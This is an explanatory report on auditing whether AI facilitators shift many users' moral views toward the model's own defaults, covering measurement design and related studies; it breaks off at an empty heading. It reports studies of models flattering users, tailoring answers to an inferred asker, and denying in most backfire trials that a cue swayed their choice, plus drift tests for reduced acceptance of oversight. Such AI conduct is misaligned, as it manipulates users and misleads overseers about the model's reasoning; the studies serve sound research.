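# Detecting directional drift in AI-assisted moral reflection across many users

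## What directional drift is and why one conversation cannot show it

Directional drift is a net movement of many people's moral views toward the positions that one language model favours, caused by their use of the model. The possibility matters because people now take moral questions to chatbots. In *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), a study of how people discuss their use of such systems, some people describe thinking through ethical dilemmas with a chatbot and getting some distance from their first emotional reaction. The experiment in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that short chats can also shift moral judgments, possibly without users noticing.

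A popular model has a very large number of conversations that involve moral reflection. If it leans one way, its users' conclusions may come to lean the same way, even though each conversation looks fair on its own. An audit for directional drift tries to detect this. Reading the conversations is not enough because of how moral reflection works, even when no machine is involved.

### Reflective equilibrium and the choice it leaves open

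Philosophers usually describe careful moral thinking as a search for *reflective equilibrium*, a term John Rawls introduced in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person starts from considered judgments, which are moral opinions formed while calm, informed and with nothing to gain from the answer. The person then looks for principles that would account for those judgments and adjusts both until they fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* calls this the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. Norman Daniels later widened the method so that judgments and principles should also fit a person's background theories, for instance about human psychology or how societies work, with all three open to revision.

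Sometimes people revise the principle. In *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, Brophy (2025) uses Rawls's example of the principle that whatever the majority wants is just, which seems plausible until it conflicts with the conviction that nobody may override a person's freedom of conscience. In other cases people revise the judgment. In an earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the method, Daniels observes that many people at first think rationing medical care by age is as bad as rationing it by race. Then they notice that everyone ages but nobody changes race, so a rule about age, applied over whole lives, need not favour some people over others. Some come to accept age rationing under certain conditions.

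The method does not settle which of the conflicting elements to revise. A Harvard seminar handout, *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007), makes this point and lists some possible rules: choose arbitrarily, make the change that seems most plausible, or make the change that really is most plausible. The last rule needs a standard outside the person's own beliefs, and philosophers disagree about whether one exists. Rawls accepted that the course of the reflection may affect where a person ends up, and there is evidence that it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2015 study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman in which professional philosophers' judgments varied with the order and wording of the cases, and expertise did not protect against these effects.

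Suppose a mother believes that strangers' needs count as much as her own family's. She also believes she was right to pay for her son's piano lessons instead of giving the money to a famine appeal. She cannot keep both beliefs as they stand. She could give up the principle and conclude that parents owe their children something extra, or give up the judgment and conclude that the money should have gone to the appeal. A chatbot might ask her whether a hungry child's need is any smaller for being far away, or what she would think of a father who felt no special pull toward his own child. A good tutor could ask either question, and neither contains anything false. But asking about the hungry child makes her more likely to give up the judgment, while asking about the father makes her more likely to give up the principle.

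### Why the tilt appears only across many conversations

Suppose 1,000 people bring this conflict to a chatbot. Without the chatbot, 500 would have given up the principle and 500 the judgment. The chatbot usually asks about the hungry child first, and 400 people give up the principle while 600 give up the judgment. It has changed the outcome for at least 100 people, but nobody can tell which ones, because any of the 600 might have given up the judgment anyway.

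A reviewer therefore learns very little about the tilt from one transcript that ends with the judgment abandoned, because the tilt is a property of the distribution of revisions. That ending is only 1.2 times as likely with the tilted chatbot as without it (60% against 50%). The 1,000 outcomes taken together are more than 500 million times as likely under a 60:40 tilt as under an even split. This calculation assumes the even split, but in practice somebody has to measure what people conclude without the chatbot.

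*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest published attempt to find this sort of influence in transcripts, has the same limit. The researchers used a language model to rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. One of their scales concerns users who hand their moral judgments over to the AI. A conversation scores "none" on it if the AI helps users clarify their own values and offers multiple perspectives without imposing a judgment. A session with the chatbot in the piano example could easily earn that score. The researchers detected no case in which a user had ended up with a value judgment that was not authentically their own, but they warn that this does not show there were none. People's authentic values seldom appear in a transcript, and the study did not follow users from one conversation to the next.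 These limits are not faults in a study designed to look for harm to individuals, but they mean that a clean result on such a scale is compatible with a good deal of drift.

Users are not much better placed to notice drift. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports that people in its experiments regarded chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased and chatbots that challenged them as highly biased. If a service relies on complaints, they will mostly be about the wrong conversations. Reading transcripts still catches crude cases, such as a chatbot that tells people outright what to believe, but it cannot rule out subtle ones.

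### The terms and a running example

The *facilitator* is the language model that guides a user's moral reflection, together with its instructions and settings, so the same model with new instructions counts as a different facilitator. A *commitment* is a moral judgment or principle that a user holds and can rate or state. A *revision* is a change in a commitment between measurements taken before and after a session.

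The *model default* on a question is the position the facilitator tends to take or favour when nobody has told it which side to take. The models tested in *Model vs. User* (2026), for example, had baseline preferences for universalism (concern for the welfare of all people and of nature) and self-direction (independence in thought and action), two categories from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of values. The paper describes these preferences but does not assess whether they are the right ones to have.

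Directional drift is a net movement of many users' commitments toward one facilitator's defaults, caused by using that facilitator. Some users may still move the other way. An auditor should establish the defaults from the facilitator itself before looking at how users' commitments changed. Otherwise, the auditor could count almost any movement as drift.

The example from here on is a fictional service whose users rate ten moral statements from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement), have one session of guided reflection, and then rate them again. The service runs two facilitators, A and B, whose defaults clearly differ on six statements, the *contrast items*, and are about the same on the other four. On the contrast item "Strangers' needs should count as much as the needs of one's own family", A's default is 80 and B's is 20. The service randomly assigns 1,000 users to A,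 1,000 to B and 1,000 to a *control arm*, whose members spend the same time reflecting on the statements without a facilitator.

For any one statement, the drift toward A's default is the average revision among A's users minus the average revision in the control arm, with revisions toward the default counted as positive. If A's users rise by an average of 5 points on the family statement and the control users rise by 2, the drift is 3 points.

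### Drift, homogenization, sycophancy and ordinary change

People's views can also change in the same sessions in several other ways that are easy to mistake for drift. Suppose half of A's users start at 30 on the family statement and half at 70, and the control users do not move. The table gives some of the patterns A's users might show afterwards, with movements much larger than auditors should expect in a real audit.

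| What happens to A's users | Lower half | Upper half | Average | Spread (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the session | 30 | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| Everyone rises by 10 points | 40 | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| Both halves move toward the middle | 40 | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Each half moves further its own way | 20 | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| Everyone goes halfway to A's default of 80 | 55 | 75 | 65 | 10 |

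*Homogenization* is a shrinking spread of views. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) raises the concern broadly, as a loss of diversity in how people write, see things and reason. As with drift, anyone who looks at one user at a time can miss it. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) models a shared writing assistant that makes each author easier to understand while the group's language becomes less varied. Drift can happen without homogenization, as when everyone rises by 10 points and the spread stays the same. The spread can also halve without changing the average, if both halves of the group move toward the middle. Both effects occur when each user moves a similar fraction of the way to the default, as in the last row. An auditor who measures only the spread could not tell that case from the one where people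 met in the middle.

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to adapt its answers to what it thinks the user believes or wants to hear. Researchers' measures of it range from agreement with factual errors to support for a user's politics, as *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) points out. Sycophancy may push people further in the direction they already lean, so that users on opposite sides move apart while the average view stays the same. In three experiments with 3,285 participants, reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, sycophantic chatbots made political attitudes more extreme and more certain.

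Sycophancy can imitate drift when most users start on the same side. If 900 of A's users begin at 70 and 100 at 30, and each group moves 10 points further its own way, the average climbs from 66 to 74. The users' starting views determined the direction of that rise, even though it looks like a pull toward A's default of 80. This may happen with personal quarrels. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), 800 people chatted with an AI about a conflict from their own lives, and those who got a sycophantic model became more convinced that they had been in the right and less willing to make amends. People who recount a quarrel probably already think they were right, so flattery would move most of them the same way whatever the model's own view of such conflicts. This is one reason the example has two facilitators. If A and B flatter equally, sycophancy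 moves both groups in the same direction, whereas drift toward each facilitator's default makes the groups' answers diverge on the contrast items.

Even a sycophantic model can bring people with opposite leanings closer together. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,510 participants ten decisions each from a set of thirty, some of them moral, such as how much money to send to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either chatted with an AI for up to four minutes or went straight to the decision. The chatbot was clearly sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration when it supported the user's leaning. Yet people who leaned toward a higher answer ended 0.113 standard deviations lower than similar people who had no chat, and people who leaned toward a lower answer ended 0.103 higher, so the gap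 between the two groups shrank by about 0.22 standard deviations. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to be more sycophantic, this narrowing nearly disappeared, but the groups still ended up no further apart than without a chat.

The two shifts nearly cancel, so this looks like convergence with almost no net direction. But "higher" means something different in each of the thirty tasks, so shifts within individual tasks could cancel out in the pooled figure. The size of the shifts is still informative. If users' answers to a statement have a standard deviation of 20 points, a shift of 0.1 standard deviations is 2 points out of 100.

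Finally, views change without any model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the same person may reach different equilibria at different times, even if the relevant facts stay the same. Philosophers have begun to use simulations to study whether different people's equilibria tend to converge, and *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) surveys some of these simulations. Someone who rates ten statements, thinks about them for half an hour and rates them again may well give different answers. So if A's users rise from 50 to 60 on the family statement and the control users do too, A's users have changed their views a lot without any drift. Drift can also occur when ratings stay the same. If A's users stay at 50 while the control users fall to 45, the facilitator has kept its users 5 points closer to its default than they would otherwise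 have been, but comparing their ratings before and after would show no change.

### What an audit has to establish

An audit of the example service has to establish five things in order. First, the auditor identifies which position facilitators A and B each favour on each statement, and how firmly. Second, the auditor checks whether users changed their views, which requires ratings steady enough to distinguish a revision from noise. Third, the auditor has to show that the facilitator caused the changes, by comparing users whom the service assigned at random. Fourth, the auditor tests whether the revisions point toward the facilitator's defaults more than chance would produce. Only after these steps can the auditor ask what the drift means, since users may move toward a model's position because it steered them or because it gave them good reasons.

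## Establishing which way the facilitator leans

To establish which position a facilitator favours by default, an auditor needs many answers to each statement, collected under conditions close to those of the service. Suppose the auditor of the fictional service asks A and B to rate the family statement from 0 to 100, and they answer 80 and 20. These single ratings could mislead, because a language model's answer to a moral question can change with the wording and with who seems to be asking. When guiding a user's reflection, a model may also favour a position that it would not state on a questionnaire.

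### Choosing questions that divide people

Language models' moral judgments differ most from people's where people disagree with one another. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) collected 1,618 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, along with 51,776 judgments from other users. They put each dilemma to ten language models as many times as people had judged it, and compared the shares of "acceptable" verdicts. The models mostly agreed with people when people were nearly unanimous. On dilemmas that split people about evenly, the GPT models' share differed from the human share by about 34 percentage points on average, and even the best models often settled on a single verdict.

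The models also drew on a narrower range of values than the Reddit commenters did. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for the commenters' ten most common. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of the commenters'. A facilitator that cites autonomy this often may favour whichever side autonomy supports, so an auditor could include statements that set autonomy against another value, such as loyalty. Reddit commenters are not a representative sample of the public, so the gap may differ for another service's users.

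When the researchers prompted the models with sets of values drawn from the human comments, alignment improved by 64%. Instructions can evidently change a model's default a great deal, so the auditor has to test the facilitator with the service's own instructions and settings. Testing the model without them could give a different result.

### Rewording and reversing the questions

Suppose you are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* uses this example to show that chatbots tend to answer "no" both when asked whether to leave the call to help and when asked whether to stay on it instead, which is inconsistent.

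*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared chat models with a representative sample of 285 Americans and then with two further groups of 474 and 491 people. In moral dilemmas, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did, and most also leaned toward answering "no". Reversing the question in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit produced a gap of 4.6 percentage points in people's answers and 9.8 to 33.7 points in the models', according to 404 Media. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 showed both biases, while the version without chat training showed neither. Chat training is therefore a likely source of the biases.

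Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that even changing the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" affected models' moral judgments.

Asking each question in two opposed forms shows whether a model prefers an outcome or tends to give the same answer either way. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, use the example of a friend who can put down a badly injured deer. The model must say whether to give the instruction when the friend is waiting for one, and whether to intervene when the friend is about to act. A model that answers "no" both times favours inaction whatever happens to the deer. One that answers "yes" both times favours action, and one that gives a "yes" and a "no" favours an outcome. Across 218 contested scenarios, the share answered "no" twice ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma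 3 12B. Gemini 2.0 Flash also answered "yes" twice in another 23%, so it was inconsistent in about 29% of scenarios.

Haonan Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, puts numbers on both parts. Let p₊ be the probability that a model supports a course of action when "yes" is the answer that supports it, and p₋ the probability when "no" is. Then:

- stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1
- pull of the wording = p₊ − p₋

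Suppose a model answers "yes" 30% of the time when asked whether to leave the call, and "no" 90% of the time when asked whether to stay on it. Its stance is 0.3 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.2, which is slightly in favour of helping on a scale from −1 to 1. The pull of the wording is −0.6, strongly toward "no". An auditor who asked only whether to leave the call would have concluded that the model opposes helping.

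Huang ran 1.35 million trials on ten recent models in 23 configurations and found some bias of this sort in every one, though the kind varied. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a pull of −0.91, of which 0.70 was toward the word "no" and 0.21 toward whichever answer came last. GPT-5.6-Luna, with reasoning effort set to none, had a pull of 0.42 toward an affirmative verdict. This showed up only when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels, and the model seemed almost unaffected when the question was reversed. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a newer model shares the older ones' "no" bias, or correct every model by the same amount.

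Two other ways of asking did better. In one, the model rated a course of action and its opposite separately on numerical scales, and its stance typically varied by only 0.10 to 0.21 across equivalent wordings. In the other, the model stated its decision in its own words and a second model classified it. Two classifiers agreed on 99.3% of these answers, and the results correlated well with the ratings (median 0.87). The fictional service already uses ratings, so its auditor could have A and B rate the family statement and its reverse, "One's own family should count for more than strangers", many times in a dozen wordings each.

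Wording matters most when a model is close to undecided. Huang calculates the probability that a model supports a course of action as a logistic function of (θ ± m)/s. Here θ is the model's stance from the ratings, m is the push from the wording, and s is how gradually the model goes from rejecting to supporting. With m and s both at 0.3, an undecided model (θ = 0) supports the course 73% of the time under one wording and 27% under the other. At θ = 0.9, the figures are 98% and 88%. The best contrast items are therefore statements on which both facilitators have firm defaults.

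A lean that flips with the wording can still be useful, because it allows a test with only one facilitator. Suppose A tends toward "no" however the roommate question is worded. The service could randomly assign half of A's users to discuss whether to leave the call and the other half to discuss whether to stay on it. If A influences its users, the first half should move toward staying and the second toward leaving to help. The merits of the case cannot explain that difference, because both halves discussed the same dilemma. People are also slightly sensitive to wording, so the control arm needs both versions too. The test works only if the lean still flips in guided sessions and affects users. Maier told Dolan that whether these biases sway people was still an open question.

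### Varying who the user appears to be

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested whether a model's measured politics depends on who seems to be asking. In April 2026 they put 1,643 questions to six models: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. The questions came from the Political Compass Test (62 statements), the Pew Political Typology quiz (25 questions) and Pew's American Trends Panel surveys (the rest). They first asked every question without saying who was asking, then repeated 587 of them, including the 500 survey questions that most divide Democrats from Republicans, under six conditions that differed only in what the asker disclosed. The two phases produced 30,990 responses.

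For each survey question, the researchers measured how far the model's answer lay from those of each party's supporters. They used the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one set of answers would have to shift along the scale to match the other. When given no information about the asker, all six models leaned left on all three instruments, and on the 500 divisive questions their answers were closer to Democrats' 70–77% of the time.

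Then the researchers added one sentence: "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." The share of questions on which the models were closer to Democrats fell by 28 to 62 percentage points, to between 14% and 43%. Five of the six models also crossed to the right of centre on the Political Compass Test. The same sentence with "progressive Democrat" raised the share only to 85–93%. Measured by distance, the shift to the right was about eight times the shift to the left. An introduction from a university researcher changed each model's share by no more than 5 points.

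Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that the models treat an unidentified asker as someone who wants left-leaning answers. When asked which answer the person wanted to hear, the models picked the Democratic option 75% of the time with no cue, 87% with the progressive cue and 19% with the conservative one. When asked to describe the person, they mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of descriptions, usually citing the multiple-choice format.

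This evidence is suggestive, but a model's report of what an asker wants may not reveal what produces its answers. The researchers also point out that the models leaning furthest left moved furthest right under the conservative cue (a correlation of 0.80). But there are only six models, and one that starts further left has further to move to reach the same position. The researchers accept that the cue may also have worked partly as an instruction to answer like a conservative. Whatever the mechanism, a score from a single prompt would have been a poor guide to how these models answer conservatives.

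There may be no neutral asker to use instead. Törnberg and Schimmel tried an ordinary American, a student and a retiree. On the 30 most divisive questions these moved the answers by at most 0.035 in distance, against 0.47 for the conservative cue, but any of the three might carry a slight political association. An auditor can avoid having to choose by treating the default as a profile across the kinds of users the service has. The family statement might look like this:

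| The user appears to | A's average rating | B's average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Give no sign of a view | 84 | 16 |
| Count strangers and family equally | 90 | 38 |
| Put family first | 62 | 10 |

If half the users give no sign of a view and a quarter fall into each of the other groups, the averages are 80 for A and 20 for B, which are the defaults in the example. The statement works as a contrast item because A's rating is well above B's for every kind of user. If each facilitator echoed the view each user seemed to hold, neither would have a default for users to drift toward.

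The auditor should also keep the full distribution of answers in each cell. An average of 50 could come from a model that always answers 50 or from one that answers 0 half the time and 100 the other half. The second model might push users apart without changing their average view.

An unbalanced set of statements can also skew the result. Törnberg and Schimmel count 36 statements on the Political Compass Test for which agreement is right-wing and 20 for which it is left-wing, so a model that agreed with everything would score right of centre. An auditor can prevent this by using equal numbers of each kind.

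Users also argue for their views, and a facilitator may give way more easily to one side than to the other. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by asking models each question with no cue, with a cue favouring one option, and with a matching cue favouring the other. A typical cue was "I personally would prefer to save", followed by one of the two groups. Across three sets of questions, cues shifted the models' choices by 12 to 18 percentage points on average, while repeating the question without a cue shifted them by 1 to 2.5.

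In two of the three sets, about 40% of the cases with no detectable lean at the start were easier to push one way than the other. A facilitator that looks neutral when asked directly could therefore still end up on one side more often after talking with users who argue equally hard for both.

Some cues backfired, and in the two sets where this was common, 10.5% and 17.7% of the significant effects went against the cue. When asked afterwards, the models usually identified the cue, but in 78% of the backfire trials they denied that it had affected their choice. An auditor should therefore not rely on a facilitator's own account of its leanings. These were forced choices, many about which group of people to save, so the effect sizes may not carry over to guided reflection. However, asking each question three ways is easy to copy.

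### Testing the facilitator in its own role

Even a careful questionnaire can miss a facilitator's lean, because it collects verdicts and a facilitator mostly asks questions. In the piano example, a model might rate the family statement at exactly 50, or decline to rate it because its instructions forbid opinions, and still ask about the hungry child in most sessions. The format may also change the answers, since the models Törnberg and Schimmel tested treated multiple-choice questions as a sign that a researcher was asking.

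Alternatively, the facilitator can run whole sessions with *simulated users*, which are other language models playing people with particular commitments. In the piano example, half of the simulated users would be surer of the principle that strangers count equally, and the other half would be surer that the lessons were right. Coders then record which commitment the facilitator questioned first, which considerations it raised unprompted and which revision it proposed, without knowing which facilitator ran the session.

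Suppose facilitator A proposes giving up the judgment about the lessons in 80 of 100 sessions with users who are surer of the principle, and in 50 of 100 with users who are surer of the judgment. Facilitator B does so in 50 and 20, respectively. Both propose it 30 percentage points more often to users who are surer of the principle, which is a sign of sycophancy. With either kind of user, A proposes it 30 points more often than B, and this is the difference in their leanings. An auditor who compares A with B does not have to assume that an even split is neutral.

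Simulated users are a much weaker guide to how people would respond. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) took 30 moral scenarios from earlier studies and changed a few words, sometimes a single letter, so that the meaning changed a lot. In one scenario, someone cut off a local elder's beard "to shame him". People gave this an average rating of −2.94, where negative numbers mean immoral. Changing "shame" to "shave" raised people's average to 0.48, but GPT-4o-mini's average hardly moved, from −3.90 to −3.82. The model's ratings of the new version were also far more uniform, with a standard deviation of 0.17 against 2.26 for people. Schröder and colleagues argue that models can be expected to respond like people only when the text resembles their training data, and that researchers should check them against human answers in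 every new application.

Simulated users can also behave unrealistically in conversation. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on practical tasks and found the simulators too cooperative and too uniform in style. A simulated user that gives in easily might make a facilitator look less persistent than it would be with a real person who resists.

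*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Xindi Huang, 2026) compared how real and simulated users respond when an assistant challenges or endorses a position they have stated. Real users who replied pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. The main simulator, based on a GPT model, pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. Its reactions depended more on whether the assistant's position was correct, and it sometimes disputed the view it was supposed to hold. In a moral conversation, such a simulator might argue from its own model's defaults and distort the measurement. The choice of simulator matters, since another GPT simulator and two Claude simulators came closer to real users.

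An auditor can reduce these problems by using simulators from several model families and by opening some sessions with messages from real users. Using the same simulators for A and B also helps, because errors that affect both equally cancel in the comparison. The simulations can then show which revisions each facilitator proposes, but not how many people would accept them.

### How small a lean the measurement can detect

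If A and B look alike on a statement, they may be alike, or the measurement may be too coarse to tell them apart. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, shows how to report the difference between these cases. "Disposition drift" means a change in a model's own behaviour, for example after further training, not in its users. Kaplan trained two small open models on varying amounts of harmful advice and tested whether they became more self-interested, less willing to accept human oversight or more compliant with harmful requests. The self-interest and oversight tests each used 30 questions in six wordings.

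Kaplan first compared each model with itself by asking every question twice. The true difference is zero, so any measured difference is noise. For the self-interest questions, the 95% interval excluded zero in 2 of 40 comparisons, about as many as expected by chance. The program that classified the answers contributed only 2–16% of the variability in the comparisons, and most of the rest came from randomness in the models' answers. Adding questions would therefore have improved precision more than improving the classifier.

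The *minimum detectable drift* is the smallest change that the test would detect 80% of the time. It equals 2.8 standard errors, the sum of 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level and 0.84 for the 80% chance of detection. On the self-interest questions, it ranged from about 3 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model and its settings. Halving it takes four times as many questions. Adding new wordings of existing questions helps less than adding new questions, because answers to six versions of one question tend to be similar.

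When a comparison showed no clear change, Kaplan reported how large a change could have been missed, using the smallest range centered on zero that contains the 90% confidence interval. For example, if A's and B's average ratings differ by 1 point with a standard error of 2, the interval runs from −2.3 to 4.3. The auditor can report that any difference is probably smaller than 4.3 points in either direction, which is more informative than reporting no difference.

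Such a bound holds only for the settings tested. One of Kaplan's models, trained on advice that was 75% harmful, stayed within 3 points of a version trained only on good advice when it reasoned before answering. With reasoning switched off, it gave the acceptable answer to the self-interest questions 30 points less often than that version. An auditor should therefore test a facilitator with the reasoning setting its users get, and again if the provider changes the model.

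Before anyone looks at the users' ratings, the auditor should record the wordings, the profile of each facilitator, the assumed mix of users, which statements count as contrast items, and the expected direction of drift on each. Chance will then rarely produce what looks like drift on every item. If users' average ratings on the six contrast items are independently and equally likely to move up or down, the probability that all six match the recorded directions is 1 in 64.

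## Measuring users' moral positions before and after a session

Once the facilitators' defaults are recorded, the auditor knows which changes in users' ratings would count as drift. These changes are hard to pick out because people's moral ratings also change when nobody is trying to influence them. For *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people about six dilemmas in which someone can sacrifice one person to save five, and asked them again 6–8 days later. On a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it", 49% of the ratings changed and 14% crossed the midpoint.

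Few of these changes look like considered revisions. In a third round another week later, people who had changed a rating were more likely to change it than people who had kept theirs. Only about 17% of the changes came from people who said thinking about or discussing the dilemmas had changed their mind.

The correlation between the ratings in the first two rounds, or *retest reliability*, averaged 0.66. A value of 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else. If the fictional service's statements are equally reliable and users' ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, then one user's change between two ratings has a standard deviation of about 16.5 points even without any influence. A 10-point revision by one user is therefore weak evidence of influence. The average change across 1,000 users would have a standard deviation of about half a point from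 the same noise.

### What to ask, and when

Ratings capture small movements that yes-or-no answers miss. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) asked 130 younger and older people in Japan about two dilemmas: diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, and pushing a man off a footbridge to stop it. Participants answered on a six-point scale, then read a counterargument by ChatGPT against their answer. In the trolley-switching dilemma, older people's ratings changed significantly more than younger people's. Older people also switched sides more often, but that difference was only a trend. A move from 6 to 4 on this scale is as large as a move from 4 to 2, but only the second is a switch of sides. If ratings follow a normal distribution, an auditor who records only whether each user is above or below the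 average needs about 1.6 times as many users to detect the same small shift.

Overall, 32% of participants switched sides on diverting the trolley and 37% on the footbridge. Everyone read a counterargument, so the experiment could not measure how many would have switched without one. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's results allow a rough comparison, since one of their dilemmas was also the footbridge. Over a week, 10% of their participants crossed the midpoint, 6% moved onto it and 6% moved off it. Even together, these groups make up 22%, well below the 37% who switched on the footbridge after reading a counterargument. This suggests that the counterarguments had an effect, although the samples and scales differed.

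Each counterargument opposed whatever the person had said, so the switches were not directional drift. People who were less confident in their first answer switched more often. They may have been easier to persuade or may simply have answered less consistently. Only a control group could distinguish these explanations.

A *battery* of several questions usually gives steadier results than one question. *Beyond Trolleyology* (Gawronski and Ng, 2024) reports that two of the three scores from one battery of dilemmas had retest correlations of 0.81 and 0.84 over a month. The single dilemmas in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study had retest correlations of 0.55 to 0.74. Averaging does not guarantee steadier results, since the average of five yes-or-no answers had a retest correlation of only 0.66 in an earlier study that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong describe.

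The service's auditor can average each user's revisions over the six contrast items, counting movement toward A's default as positive. If the noise in the six ratings is independent, the standard deviation of the average is 6.7 points, compared with 16.5 for a single item. As with the questions put to the models, A's default should be agreement on half the items and disagreement on the rest, so that users who become more inclined to agree with every item do not seem to move toward A.

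The auditor also has to decide whether to measure users' views only on the statements they discussed. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Yue Teng and colleagues had a chatbot try to change participants' ratings of how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who does poor work. Participants also rated how severely the person who committed each act deserved to be punished, which the chatbot was not told to influence. Overall, punishment ratings moved modestly in the chatbot's direction right after the chat (d = 0.31), but two weeks later they did not differ detectably from those in the control condition. A change in one moral judgment may therefore barely affect another that seems closely related.

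The service could have each user rate all six contrast items but discuss only three, chosen at random. If only the ratings of the discussed items change, the influence may be narrow, or users may be repeating what they just said. If the other ratings change too, users may have adopted a more general principle.

An audit needs ratings taken both right after the session and weeks later. The immediate ratings capture the most influence, including any that will fade within days. The later ratings show what lasts, but they are noisier, and some users will not return to give them.

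### Separating concern for outcomes from rejection of harm

Suppose A tends to favour harming one person to save several, and its users become more willing to accept this. They may have come to care more about outcomes or become less reluctant to do harm. *Process dissociation* distinguishes these two changes using matched pairs of dilemmas. *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making* (Conway and Gawronski, 2013) used it to study moral judgment, and *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare the effects of two chatbots with opposed moral instructions.

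*Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* (Ludwig, Reisenzein and Hiemisch, 2020) illustrates the method with a driver who can avoid hitting a mother and child only by swerving into an old lady. This dilemma is *incongruent* because concern for outcomes is a reason to swerve, while refusal to do harm is a reason not to. In the *congruent* version, a group of children replaces the old lady, so both are reasons not to swerve.

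The method assumes that a person decides by outcomes with probability U. If outcomes do not decide the matter, the person rejects the harm anyway with probability D, and otherwise accepts it. This gives:

- P(reject harm, congruent) = U + (1 − U) × D
- P(reject harm, incongruent) = (1 − U) × D

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives U, and rearranging the second gives D:

- U = P(reject harm, congruent) − P(reject harm, incongruent)
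- D = P(reject harm, incongruent) / (1 − U)

For example, a user who rejects harm in 9 of 10 congruent dilemmas and 6 of 10 incongruent ones has U = 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and D = 0.6 / 0.7 = 0.86. The table shows two ways this user might change after a session.

| | Rejects harm, congruent | Rejects harm, incongruent | U | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the session | 90% | 60% | 0.30 | 0.86 |
| After, mainly more concern for outcomes | 90% | 40% | 0.50 | 0.80 |
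| After, less rejection of harm | 70% | 40% | 0.30 | 0.57 |

An auditor who asked only about incongruent dilemmas would see the same fall from 60% to 40% in both cases.

Some evidence suggests that the two scores measure different things. Conway and Gawronski found that a distracting mental task lowered U but not D, while encouraging empathy raised D but not U. Ludwig and colleagues compared dilemmas in which the harm is the means of saving others with dilemmas in which it is a side effect. When the harm was the means, average D was higher (0.80 against 0.62) and average U was lower (0.28 against 0.55). The usual measure, the share of people accepting harm in incongruent dilemmas, was also lower (39% against 71%), but it can't show that the differences in D and U both contributed. Ludwig and colleagues caution that D may reflect emotional aversion to harm, explicit moral principles or both.

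In these dilemmas, rejecting harm always means doing nothing. A facilitator that favours inaction, as many language models do, could therefore raise its users' D scores without making them more opposed to harm. The *CNI model*, which Gawronski and Ng review, addresses this by adding dilemmas in which a moral norm calls for action. In one, a hospital director can send an infected student home for life-saving treatment, at the risk of spreading a virus. The model separately estimates sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N) and a general preference for inaction (I). The inaction score has a one-month retest correlation of 0.41, making it much less stable than the other two, so changes in it are harder to detect.

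These methods suit comparisons between groups better than judgments about individuals. With ten dilemmas of each kind, the example user's U score has a standard error of about 0.18. Noise can make U negative, which is impossible for a probability. Ludwig and colleagues set such scores to zero, but this raises the average in groups where U is low, so an auditor who only compares averages may do better to keep the negative scores. The method also requires users to answer 20 dilemmas before the session and again afterwards. This is worthwhile only if the facilitators differ on doing harm for a better outcome, and the family statement does not involve that question.

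### Regression to the mean

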